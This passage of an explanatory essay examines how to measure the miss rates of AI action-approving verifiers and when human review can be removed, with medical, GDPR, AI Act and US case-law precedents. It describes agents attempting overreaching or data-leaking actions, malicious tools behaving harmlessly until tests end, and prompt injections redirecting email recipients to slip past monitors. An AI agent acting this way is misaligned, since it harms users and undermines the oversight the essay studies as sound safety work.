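A stricter verifier could not have achieved this by reading the same text. When Caper's verifier had the whole conversation but no record of effects, it let harm occur in 17.6% of the tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the record, it let harm occur in 7.8% of the tasks and blocked 1.0% of the twins. As with OpenAI's code reviewer, better information reduced both kinds of error.

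Letting the agent inspect and undo its own changes worked less well. In YoloFS, a system that does this, harm remained in 35.3% of the hidden-tool tasks. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 runs, but the damage stayed in most of the others.

Trying a command first adds only about half a second when Caper allows the command. But restoring a saved copy can't undo a sent email or a leaked password, so the test environment had no network access. A malicious tool could also act harmlessly until the trial ended, and the benchmarks didn't include an attacker who adapted to Caper this way. Wu and colleagues recommend combining Caper with a sandbox, and with human review when the stakes are high.

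### Where people still approve actions themselves

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it said that a 17% miss rate is a substantial improvement for someone who would otherwise skip all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. It advised against using auto mode to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The August announcement repeats this advice for production systems, despite the results of the tester study.

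Anthropic now requires a human decision for some actions. The verifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outsider, even if the user asks for it. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Organisations can add other actions to this category. The verifier tends to mistake vague requests for consent, and listing an action here protects against that error, as long as the verifier recognises the action.

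Some customers in Vorwerck's article set their own limits. A cloud engineer at Gusto checks each action himself when the agent works on production infrastructure, and says he weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be. The engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf, he reads the review before it goes out. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the platform team's manager has configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, because he doesn't like Claude communicating with other people on his behalf.

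## How much evidence does it take to remove the human reviewer?

People who review every flag learn the verifier's precision without a separate study. In the million-command example, they confirm 83 of the day's 4,083 flags, so precision is 2%. The reviews don't show the miss rate, because any dangerous commands the verifier missed are among the 995,917 that nobody read. From the reviews alone, the number of dangerous commands that day could be anywhere from 83 to nearly a million.

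Before an organisation lets a verifier act alone, it needs to know what the verifier misses. Trials of medical software can measure this by giving every patient a reference test, regardless of the software's result. For a verifier that approves actions, the equivalent is to have people review commands it did not flag.

### What does a random audit cost?

In the most direct random audit, people read randomly chosen commands until they have found enough dangerous ones, then count how many of those the verifier flagged. If 1 command in 10,000 is dangerous, finding 300 takes about 3 million reviews. At five minutes each, that is 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 people. At $5 a review, the audit costs $15 million.

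Auditors can reduce the amount of checking by sorting the commands into groups first. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) group a model's answers by the model's stated confidence, sample at random within each group, and weight the results by group size. This works even for a badly overconfident model, because its confidence only determines the groups. With 200 checked answers, the typical error in estimating one model's accuracy on exam questions was about 2.5 percentage points when larger groups got more of the checks, compared with 4.6 points when every group got the same number.

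When dangerous commands are rare, auditors may need to give a small group of commands far more reviews than its size alone would justify. Suppose that 15 of the day's 17 misses are in the tenth of unflagged commands that the verifier scored as most dangerous. Under the best plan, auditors would devote nearly half their reviews to that tenth, and would need about 60% fewer reviews overall than with a plain random sample. They would still have to read some of the other nine-tenths to find the dangerous commands that the verifier was confident were safe.

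An AI auditor, like the one OpenAI uses on unflagged traffic, cheaply finds some of the verifier's misses, but its count is only a minimum because it can miss the same commands as the verifier.

### The rule of three

Suppose auditors have collected n dangerous commands and the verifier flagged them all. If its true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is

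(1 − m)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The rule of three therefore says that if there are no misses in n cases, the miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With no misses in 300 cases, the bound is about 1%, and with none in 3,000, it is about 0.1%.

A single miss in 300 cases raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6%. An operator who finds one miss needs about 475 cases in total to show that the rate is under 1%.

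The rule also implies that a modest audit of unflagged commands can prove little. Suppose an operator wants to show only that the verifier's miss rate is below 50%, meaning that it misses fewer dangerous commands than it catches. With 83 catches a day, the operator must show that fewer than 1 in 12,000 unflagged commands is dangerous. That takes 36,000 reviews, or 3,000 hours of reading, with no dangerous command found. Even though the true miss rate is 17%, there is a 46% chance that the auditors would find at least one miss in those reviews and have to keep reading.

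Small samples also make thresholds unstable. Nie and colleagues set their proof filter's threshold so that it rejected none of the valid proofs in the test set, which meant a single valid proof with a bad score could determine the threshold. With one model, the filter rejected an average of 34% of the wrong research-level proofs, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points across resamples of the model's judgements. Even if a filter rejects none of the 50 valid proofs in a test set, it could still reject nearly 6% of valid proofs in general.

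When there are misses, an interval estimate gives the range of true miss rates reasonably compatible with the result. Anthropic's 17% miss rate on 52 overreaching actions presumably means nine misses, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. If 100 of a day's million commands are dangerous, the verifier would miss about 9 to 30 of them.

Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five percentage points would take about 220 cases, and plus or minus two points would take nearly 1,400. More cases wouldn't help with the overreaching actions that nobody noticed, because the interval doesn't account for them.

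### Can synthetic cases fill the gap?

Examples of real dangerous actions are scarce because an agent has to attempt one in a real session and someone has to recognise it. Synthetic cases are easier to produce. Anthropic's verifier missed 5.7% of the 1,000 artificial data leaks, and that sample is large enough to give a narrow 95% interval of about 4.4% to 7.3%.

That precision applies only to attempts like the ones Anthropic generated. The same verifier missed about three times as large a share of the real overreaching actions, a different kind of danger. The overall miss rate therefore depends on the mix of dangerous commands in a company's traffic, which synthetic tests can't measure. At those two rates, the verifier would miss about 16% of dangerous commands if 90% were overreaching actions and 10% were leaks, and about 7% if the proportions were reversed.

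A huge test set doesn't help either if all its cases are built from the same templates. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026), a preprint about security gates for AI agents, calculates that if a gate produced no false positives in 10,000 such cases, its true false-positive rate would be below 0.038%. But the paper acknowledges that its template tests can't show whether a gate would catch attacks it wasn't tuned for.

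Failures on synthetic cases are more informative than successes. If a verifier misses a realistic attempt to upload a password file, it has a weakness that needs fixing, even if such attempts are rare. A verifier that catches all 1,000 synthetic cases may still miss a different kind of attack.

### Letting a model decide only some cases

An operator can let a verifier decide some cases alone without showing that it is reliable on all of them. Selective prediction, like Chow's reject option, sends a person the cases where the model isn't confident enough. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a 2017 method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that limits the error rate on the cases the model decides. The limit holds with high probability, provided new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

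Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, apply the idea to model judges that predict which of two answers people would prefer. They begin with a calibration set, usually 500 comparisons that people have labelled. Starting with the judge's most confident verdicts, they count its disagreements with people and calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. They then lower the confidence threshold step by step as long as that limit stays within the target. When a cheap judge isn't confident enough, the case goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, it remains undecided.

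In a test on summaries, the target was 90% agreement with people. The judges decided 56% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random repetitions, in line with the 90% success rate the method is meant to guarantee. When the researchers instead chose the threshold that just met the target on the calibration set, with no allowance for chance, GPT-4 decided 58% of the cases but met the target less than half the time.

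The judges mostly left the right cases undecided. In a test on chatbot answers, people agreed with one another less often on the comparisons the judges left undecided than on those the judges decided.

A 90% target would be far too loose for many decisions, and stricter targets require many more labels. If there are no disagreements, this method needs 22 confident verdicts to certify a disagreement rate below 10%. In the earlier example, where a review cost $5 and an error cost $5,000, skipping review made sense only if the verifier was wrong less than 0.11% of the time. Certifying that rate would take about 2,100 verdicts with no mistakes.

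### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control needs fewer labels but gives a weaker guarantee. The operator sets a limit α on the error rate and chooses the most permissive threshold for which

(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of labelled cases, and "errors" is the number of mistakes the threshold would have let through. The extra 1 counts the next case as a mistake, which is the worst outcome. With no errors, 99 cases are enough for a 1% limit, while the rule of three requires 300.

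The limit holds only on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out that the threshold chosen from any one set can have a true error rate above the limit. This may be acceptable to a company that calibrates hundreds of verifiers, but less so to one that calibrates a single verifier for its payment system.

The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Formally, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared is equally likely.

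*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adapts the approach to model judges. In effect, the judge gains α points for each correct verdict above the confidence threshold and loses 1 − α for each wrong one, where α is the error limit, and it needs a total of at least one point on the calibration set. With a 10% limit, it needs ten correct verdicts if it makes no mistakes, and nine more for each mistake. *SCOPE* also shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders, because a judge that prefers the first answer regardless of content can be confident and wrong.

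With a 10% limit, the error rate on decided cases averaged between 9.7% and 9.9% in the main tests. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest judge, decided 54% of the cases on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. With a 5% limit, it decided only 7%.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a formula that helps explain the drop. If a model is wrong on a share μ of all cases and the limit α is lower than μ, then it must leave at least this share undecided:

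(μ − α) / (1 − α)

The Llama judge was wrong on 23.3% of the MT-Bench cases. To keep errors within 5% of the cases it decided, it had to leave at least 19% of all cases undecided, but it left 93%. The 19% minimum assumes that the confidence score ranks every wrong verdict below every right one, and the judge's score was far less accurate than that. Better confidence estimates could therefore save many human reviews even if the judge's verdicts didn't improve.

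Other methods keep the same arrangement. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first produces a shortlist that probably contains the answer people would choose, then selects one automatically only if it can certify the choice. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) sends a comparison to a person when the judge's preference is too weak. This method also depends on exchangeability.

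### Why a low average error can mean little

When dangerous commands are rare, a certificate for the average error rate can be worthless, because even a verifier that allows every command would meet a 1% limit. To limit the miss rate itself, the operator has to calibrate on dangerous commands, and finding each one takes thousands of reviews.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar problem within a single action. When an agent sends an email, hidden instructions in a web page might change the recipient or the text, and changing the recipient is usually much worse. In the paper's data, fields that determine where an action goes make up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit on the average across all fields could allow malicious changes to about 8% of these destination fields. In one test, the system let through every attacked destination field, yet the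 overall rate was only 2.9%.

Rahman and colleagues therefore calibrate a separate threshold for each type of field. This works for destinations, which had between 145 and 531 calibration cases per model. But there were at most 22 cases involving passwords and other credentials, and even if all 22 were clean, the lowest limit anyone could certify would be 1 in 23, or about 4%. They have to pool such rare fields with other high-risk ones, so credentials don't get a separate guarantee.

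### Can a second model supply the evidence?

If human labels are the main expense, another model could do most of the labelling. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues tested whether a verifier could reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate how often a model answers correctly.

The verifier accepts or rejects each answer. Let s be the share of right answers it accepts and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. Here f is the false-positive rate, as with a proof filter. If it accepts a share q of all answers, the model's true accuracy is

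(q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers (s) and 40% of wrong ones (f), and accepts 78.5% of the model's answers overall. The model's accuracy is then 70%. Someone who wrongly believed that f was 30% would calculate 74.6%. People therefore have to label enough answers to measure s and f accurately, and the closer the two rates are, the more an error in either one distorts the estimate.

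The table shows how many human labels a verifier needs to match the precision of 1,000 labels used directly. It uses Choi and colleagues' formula and assumes that the model is right 70% of the time and that the verifier accepts 95% of right answers.

| Wrong answers the verifier accepts | Verdicts that are right | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | about 390 |
| 20% | 90.5% | about 630 |
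| 30% | 87.5% | about 950 |
| 40% | 84.5% | about 1,410 |
| 50% | 81.5% | about 2,150 |

A verifier whose verdicts are right 84.5% of the time sounds useful, but in this example it increases the human work by about 40%.

Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, which gave 56 pairs of a verifier and a model being judged. Only six pairs needed fewer human labels than direct checking, and none did on MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images. Most verifiers accepted nearly all the right answers, but several also accepted many wrong ones. GPT-5.5 accepted 40% of the wrong answers on MMMU-Pro.

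The best result was a reduction of about 30% in human labels, when GPT-5.5 checked Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5 were right 84% of the time, but the method needed four times as many labels as direct checking. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use one strong model to measure another.

Even the six successes rest on optimistic assumptions. The comparison treats the verifier's judgements as free and unlimited, and assumes that researchers can pick the ideal mix of right and wrong answers to label. In practice, people would have to check the answers first to know which were right. With the verifier's running costs included, the least favourable of the six pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than about $21.55.

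Multiple-choice questions are also easy for people to check against an answer key, and the results may differ for proofs or code. The study doesn't show that the verifiers are useless as filters. A filter can reduce how much people have to read even when its exact error rates are unknown, but an organisation needs to know those rates before it removes the human reviewer.

### What makes a certificate expire?

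A certificate describes a particular verifier checking a particular agent's work. The 17% miss rate that Anthropic published in March was for a verifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the company replaces the verifier's model or the agent's, the old figure is only a guess at the new pair's miss rate, and the wide differences between pairs in the study by Choi and colleagues suggest it could be a poor one.

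Calibration can still work when the model being judged changes. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another, and the judges still met the target more than 90% of the time.

Random audits are slow to detect a change for the worse. Suppose an update raises the miss rate from 17% to 34%. Auditors who read 1,000 random unflagged commands a day would find a miss about every 29 days instead of about every 59, so it could take them months to notice. Rerunning 1,000 synthetic cases could reveal the change the same afternoon, if the update affected the kinds of danger in the test.

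Changes in traffic can void a certificate even if both models stay the same. In Kotte's tests, thresholds calibrated on earlier parts of a dataset exceeded their error limit on later parts in 15 of 25 runs. Adjusting the threshold as results came in reduced this to 1 of 25. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and applied the threshold to a different one, errors exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases, and adjusting the threshold didn't help. This was a severe test, because the models were wrong at least 40% of the time on the new data and the limit was 10%.

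*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows that the average error rate can rise by roughly no more than the share of traffic that has changed. This is reassuring only if the error limit is loose. If 2% of the commands are of a new kind, a certified rate of 10% could rise to 12%, while a certified rate of 0.1% could rise to 2.1%.

Some newer methods keep their guarantee when the traffic changes, but they may stop deciding cases. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested several methods on 16 streams of questions arranged in a deliberately unfavourable order. A fixed threshold exceeded its limit in 14 streams, and standard conformal risk control did so in four. The new method never exceeded its limit, but in nine streams it did not act on any case. It also needs an exact automatic check of the answers, and the paper excludes model judges.

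Kotte's version also broke no limits in the 16 transfers, but it needs the right answer to every case, including the ones it left undecided. Kotte proves that no method can guarantee its limit under arbitrary change if it is given only the results of the cases it decided. An action approver usually has the opposite problem, because people label the commands it escalates as part of their work, but nobody labels the ones it allows. Random audits would supply only some of those missing labels.

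People and agents can also adapt to the check. Claude Code users who tired of permission prompts wrote rules to avoid them, which changes which commands reach a verifier. OpenAI found that attackers could mislead its action approver into allowing commands. Rahman and colleagues tested a milder attack, in which the attacker tries several hidden instructions and uses the one that is hardest to detect. Their separate thresholds stayed within the limits, but they call this an experimental result, not a certificate. The test excluded attackers who optimise their instructions using the model's internal calculations.

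Zhang and colleagues describe a guarantee that holds however the model behaves, because it comes from randomly chosen checks instead of past data. Suppose a model gives C as the product of two large matrices, A and B. A person can pick a random column of 0s and 1s, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same column. A wrong answer has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing each check, so it has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five independent checks. The guarantee also has to allow for the person's own mistakes. Few tasks have a test like this. For example, there is no such test for whether a user who asked to "clean up old branches" meant the ones on the shared server.

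The last threat is that the verifier and whoever checks it make the same mistakes. Two verifiers that each miss 17% of dangerous commands together miss about 3% if their errors are independent, but still 17% if they miss the same commands. Badshah and colleagues cite earlier research showing that model judges tend to favour their own outputs, though they don't measure this themselves.

People can also miss the same things a verifier misses. In Anthropic's tester study, the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the verifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the verifier's. Treating the testers' decisions as the correct labels would have given the verifier a miss rate of 4% (six of the 143 dangerous commands that the testers blocked), when the actual rate was 11%.

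## What have regulators and courts required before software decides alone?

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The FDA relied partly on a trial that gave patients a reference test regardless of the software's result. IDx-DR was the first system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to give a diagnostic result without a doctor also reading the image.

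### The trial behind IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR lets a family doctor's office do the first check. According to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), if the device detects more than mild disease, the patient should see an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient should return for screening in 12 months.

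*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, none of whom had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded these by majority vote without knowing the software's result. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, but an outside firm held the locked software so that IDx couldn't change it or look at the results early.

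The researchers could compare the software with the experts for 819 people:

| | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software said refer | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software said rescreen in a year | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Doctors call recall "sensitivity", and their "specificity" is one minus the false-positive rate. The published figures, 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from the rates in the raw counts. Partway through the trial, the researchers began looking for patients with high blood sugar to find enough cases of the disease, and the model corrects the specificity for this.

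About 73% of the referrals in the table were correct, even though the software wrongly flagged about one healthy person in ten, because the disease is common. Even among the 500 people recruited without regard to blood sugar, 19% had it. If the disease were as rare as the dangerous commands in the million-command example, the same error rates would produce more than 1,000 false positives for every correct referral.

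The high base rate also made the trial practical. Fewer than 900 reference tests found 198 cases, while a random audit of commands might need millions of reviews to find as many.

To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, and it did. Abràmoff and colleagues also say the system beat a goal of 85% for sensitivity. The estimate was above 85%, but its 95% interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be a little below the goal. Another 40 people had no complete expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

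The misses were mostly milder cases. The software identified 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. It gave no result for 33 people because their photographs weren't good enough, and ten of them had the disease, so a clinic can't assume that a patient without a result is free of it.

### What happens after a positive result

The FDA's authorisation covers adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. After a positive result, a specialist examines the eye before anyone treats it, so a false positive wastes an appointment but shouldn't lead to unnecessary treatment. The software acts alone only when the result is negative, because then no specialist looks at the eye. In the trial, 25 of the 581 people it cleared, or about 1 in 23, had the disease.

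For comparison, Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examined eyes directly and found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Those doctors didn't examine the trial's patients, but their results make it unlikely that a specialist would have found every case.

A doctor might notice other diseases, though, and that chance is lost when the software decides alone. Eleven people in the trial had a change in the optic nerve that can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software cleared six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had some form of glaucoma. These don't count as misses, because IDx-DR isn't meant to detect glaucoma.

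The software performed worse in the clinic than an almost identical system had in the laboratory, where sensitivity was 97%. The laboratory's experts graded the same photographs that the software saw, whereas the trial's experts had better images covering more than twice as much of the retina. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* summarises a Dutch study that found a sensitivity of 79% to 91%, depending on the grading standard.

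The FDA cleared a second system, EyeArt, in 2020. Its maker reports 96% sensitivity and 88% specificity, according to *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease*. Both systems screen for one disease in one kind of image. IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts liability for the system's results by contract, so the clinician doesn't have to. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional.

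### Mammograms with fewer readers

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce that work while leaving the decision to people. According to Lund University, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some are cancers the radiologists missed, and others grew after the screening.

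| | Standard double reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | about 80% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 100% | 56% |

The interval cancer rates are from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and the specificity and the 73.8% are from epocrates, a reference service for doctors. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites earlier analyses of the trial that found a 44% lower workload and 29% more cancers detected. The 80% follows from these figures. Radiologists in the standard group must have found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women. A 29% increase brings that to about 6.4, which is about 80% of the total when the 1.55 interval cancers are included.

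Detection rose without an increase in false positives. Specificity was 98.5% in each group, so about 15 in every 1,000 healthy women got a false positive.

Some coverage claims more than the trial showed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* credits AI with a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. That figure is the difference between the two interval cancer rates, roughly 82 women versus 93, and chance could easily produce a gap of 11. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was no worse than double reading, and the evidence for that is convincing.

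A 44% cut from two readings leaves about 1.1 per woman, so at least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram. We can't learn from the trial how many cancers the software would have missed if nobody had read the low-risk images. Finding out would require a different trial, which would be harder to justify to the women taking part. A woman in Sweden would be giving up readings by two radiologists, whereas someone who gets a result from IDx-DR might otherwise have had no eye examination.

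### When does a score count as a decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 normally wouldn't cover deleting a branch in a code repository, because that isn't a decision about a person.

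A company can automate a decision under three exceptions: if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person express their view, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

The obvious way around Article 22 is to have software produce a score and a person sign the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused the claimant, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some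 that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court held that the score itself was a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that people would lose their protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

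A company therefore can't escape Article 22 just by putting a person at the end of the process, because it matters how much that person relies on the score. Relying on it in "almost all cases" is clearly too much, but the Court didn't say where the limit is. A bank whose staff overturned one low score in five would have a better argument, but the judgment doesn't settle whether it would win.

The ruling doesn't ban credit scores, and SCHUFA could still rely on an exception, for instance if German law authorised its scoring, although the German court seriously doubted that it did. The case didn't depend on the score's accuracy. The Court mentions sound statistical methods and a low risk of error as safeguards that a law authorising automated decisions must require, but these safeguards don't by themselves make a prohibited decision lawful.

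### Human oversight under the AI Act

The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

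For most high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person be able to stop the system, which Baum and Laux call a switch. It doesn't require a gate, their term for having a person approve each output.

In remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose a stadium compares 100,000 visitors with a list of banned fans, ten of whom turn up. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the software produces 9 correct matches and about 100 false ones. If two people check every match, they carry out about 218 checks in total.

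If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, one reviewer would let through about 20 in every 100. If two independent reviewers both had to confirm a match, about 4 would get through, or more if a close resemblance fooled them both. A second reviewer also adds another chance of rejecting a correct match, and neither reviewer can catch a banned fan whom the software missed.

The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in those settings can lead to an arrest, so this exception may remove the second check where people most need it.

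None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, which include biometrics and credit scoring according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules has until 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

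The delay gives standards bodies time to work out what "effective" oversight means. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that this is hard. It is much harder for an inspector to check whether the person beside a stop button recognises their own automation bias than to check that the button works.

### Images that nobody had opened

United States criminal law offers a clear example of what happens when a company skips human review. Google checks files in its users' accounts against images its employees have previously identified as child sexual abuse material. It compares hashes, short codes calculated from each file, so nobody has to look at the new file. Federal law doesn't require Google to search for these images, but the company must report any it finds to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearing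 house for such reports.

In June 2015 Google's software flagged four images attached to emails in Luke Wilson's account. Google automatically reported them to NCMEC, which passed the report to a police task force in San Diego. No one at Google or NCMEC had opened the images. An officer then looked at them without a warrant. He used descriptions of them to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home, where police found thousands more. Wilson was sentenced to 11 years in prison.

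The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated a conviction in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). The US constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before searching someone's private files, but an exception for "private searches" lets them look at what a private party has already examined. The government argued that Google's scan was such a search.

The court disagreed because the software had attached only a general label to each image, and the officer learned what the images showed by opening them. A Google employee had presumably viewed matching images earlier, but those belonged to other people. The right to privacy is personal, so that viewing didn't reduce Wilson's rights in his own files, even if the copies were identical.

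According to the officer, Google's software had flagged all four images correctly, but the court still threw out the conviction. The court criticised how little it knew about the software, which a Google manager had described only vaguely in a two-page declaration, but its main argument would have applied even if the matching system were perfect.

Google saved a few minutes of an employee's time by not opening the images. The San Diego task force now gets a warrant before opening any report that the provider hasn't viewed. To use invented times, suppose an employee needs one minute to confirm a report and an officer needs three hours to prepare a warrant application. For 1,000 reports, the company saves about 17 hours. If police follow up only 200 of them, they spend 600 hours preparing applications, and judges have to read all 200. Skipping the employee's review shifts work from a company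 that can hire more reviewers to the police and courts, which may not be able to hire more staff.

There are good reasons not to send the job of viewing the images back to Google. Looking at them all day is distressing, and each viewing intrudes further on the account holder, who may have done nothing wrong. Better documentation could make warrants easier to obtain. The Ninth Circuit accepted that police might have obtained one without opening the images if they had told the judge more about Google's screening process. In *United States v. Maher*, the Second Circuit also rejected the private-search argument, but said a hash match may well be enough to justify a warrant.

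Other courts have reached the opposite conclusion. Federal appeals courts covering Texas and Ohio allowed similar searches, and a California state court upheld the search of the same four images. According to the Daily Journal, the government conceded in a later Ninth Circuit case, *United States v. Holmes*, that a similar search was unlawful, but argued that it should keep the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith or would have found it anyway. A provider that skips review therefore can't be sure how a court will treat its flag.

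### Should the law require a person however accurate the software is?

The FDA assessed whether IDx-DR made few enough mistakes for one defined use, while the Ninth Circuit considered whether a person had already looked at the material.

| Rule | What it demands | Would better software remove the person? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation of IDx-DR | Low enough error rates for a defined use | Yes, for the reading of the image |
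| GDPR Article 22 | A real human decision, unless an exception applies | No |
| AI Act, general oversight duty | People who can monitor, override and stop the system | No, but they needn't approve each output |
| AI Act, biometric identification | Confirmation by two people, with exceptions | No |
| *Wilson* | A warrant, unless a private party has viewed the file | No, but good evidence could make a warrant easier to get |

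One argument for requiring human review is that generally accurate software can still be wrong about someone if its data about them is wrong. OQ said SCHUFA's records about her contained errors. A person who listened to her might have corrected them, but a better formula wouldn't have. An overall accuracy figure can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group, and the GDPR's preamble gives discrimination as a reason for its safeguards.

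The warrant requirement is also meant to make police justify a search to a judge who doesn't work for them, and the effort this takes discourages them from searching everyone. On this view, the effort of review is partly intended. More accurate software may help police persuade a judge, but it doesn't strengthen their claim to search without asking one.

The main objection to requiring a human reviewer is that the reviewer may not catch much. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than one dangerous command in seven, and radiologists often followed wrong suggestions from an AI. A law that requires a reviewer's signature can't easily make the reviewer think, and the company may then blame the reviewer for the software's mistake. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a similar warning from people who work in AI governance that oversight depends on training and authority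 and can't solve every problem.

Requiring a human reviewer can also leave patients worse off. At the rate found in the unselected part of the IDx-DR trial, 194 of every 1,000 people with diabetes have more than mild retinopathy. If half of the 1,000 see an ophthalmologist who finds 73% of cases, about 71 people learn that they have the disease. If all 1,000 have a photograph taken at their family doctor's office, IDx-DR correctly refers about 169. Even if only half of those go to the specialist, about 85 learn that they have the disease, assuming the specialist confirms every case. A law requiring a doctor to read every image would protect some patients from the software's misses, but others might never get a photograph taken.

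Giving people the right to contest a decision takes less reviewer time than checking every decision. If a lender automatically refuses 100,000 applications a year and a full review takes half an hour, reviewing every refusal takes 50,000 hours. If 2% of the refused applicants object, reviewing their cases takes 1,000 hours. The reviewer also gets information from the applicant that the software didn't have. But people who don't know they can object, or don't know that their record is wrong, get no review, and nobody objects when the software mistakenly approves a loan. The lender would still need to audit a random sample of decisions to find those errors.

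I think a legal requirement for human review is easiest to defend when the reviewer has information or authority the software lacks, as with a bank employee who can correct a false debt record or a judge who can refuse a warrant. It is much harder to defend when the reviewer only looks at the same photograph as the software and usually agrees with it.
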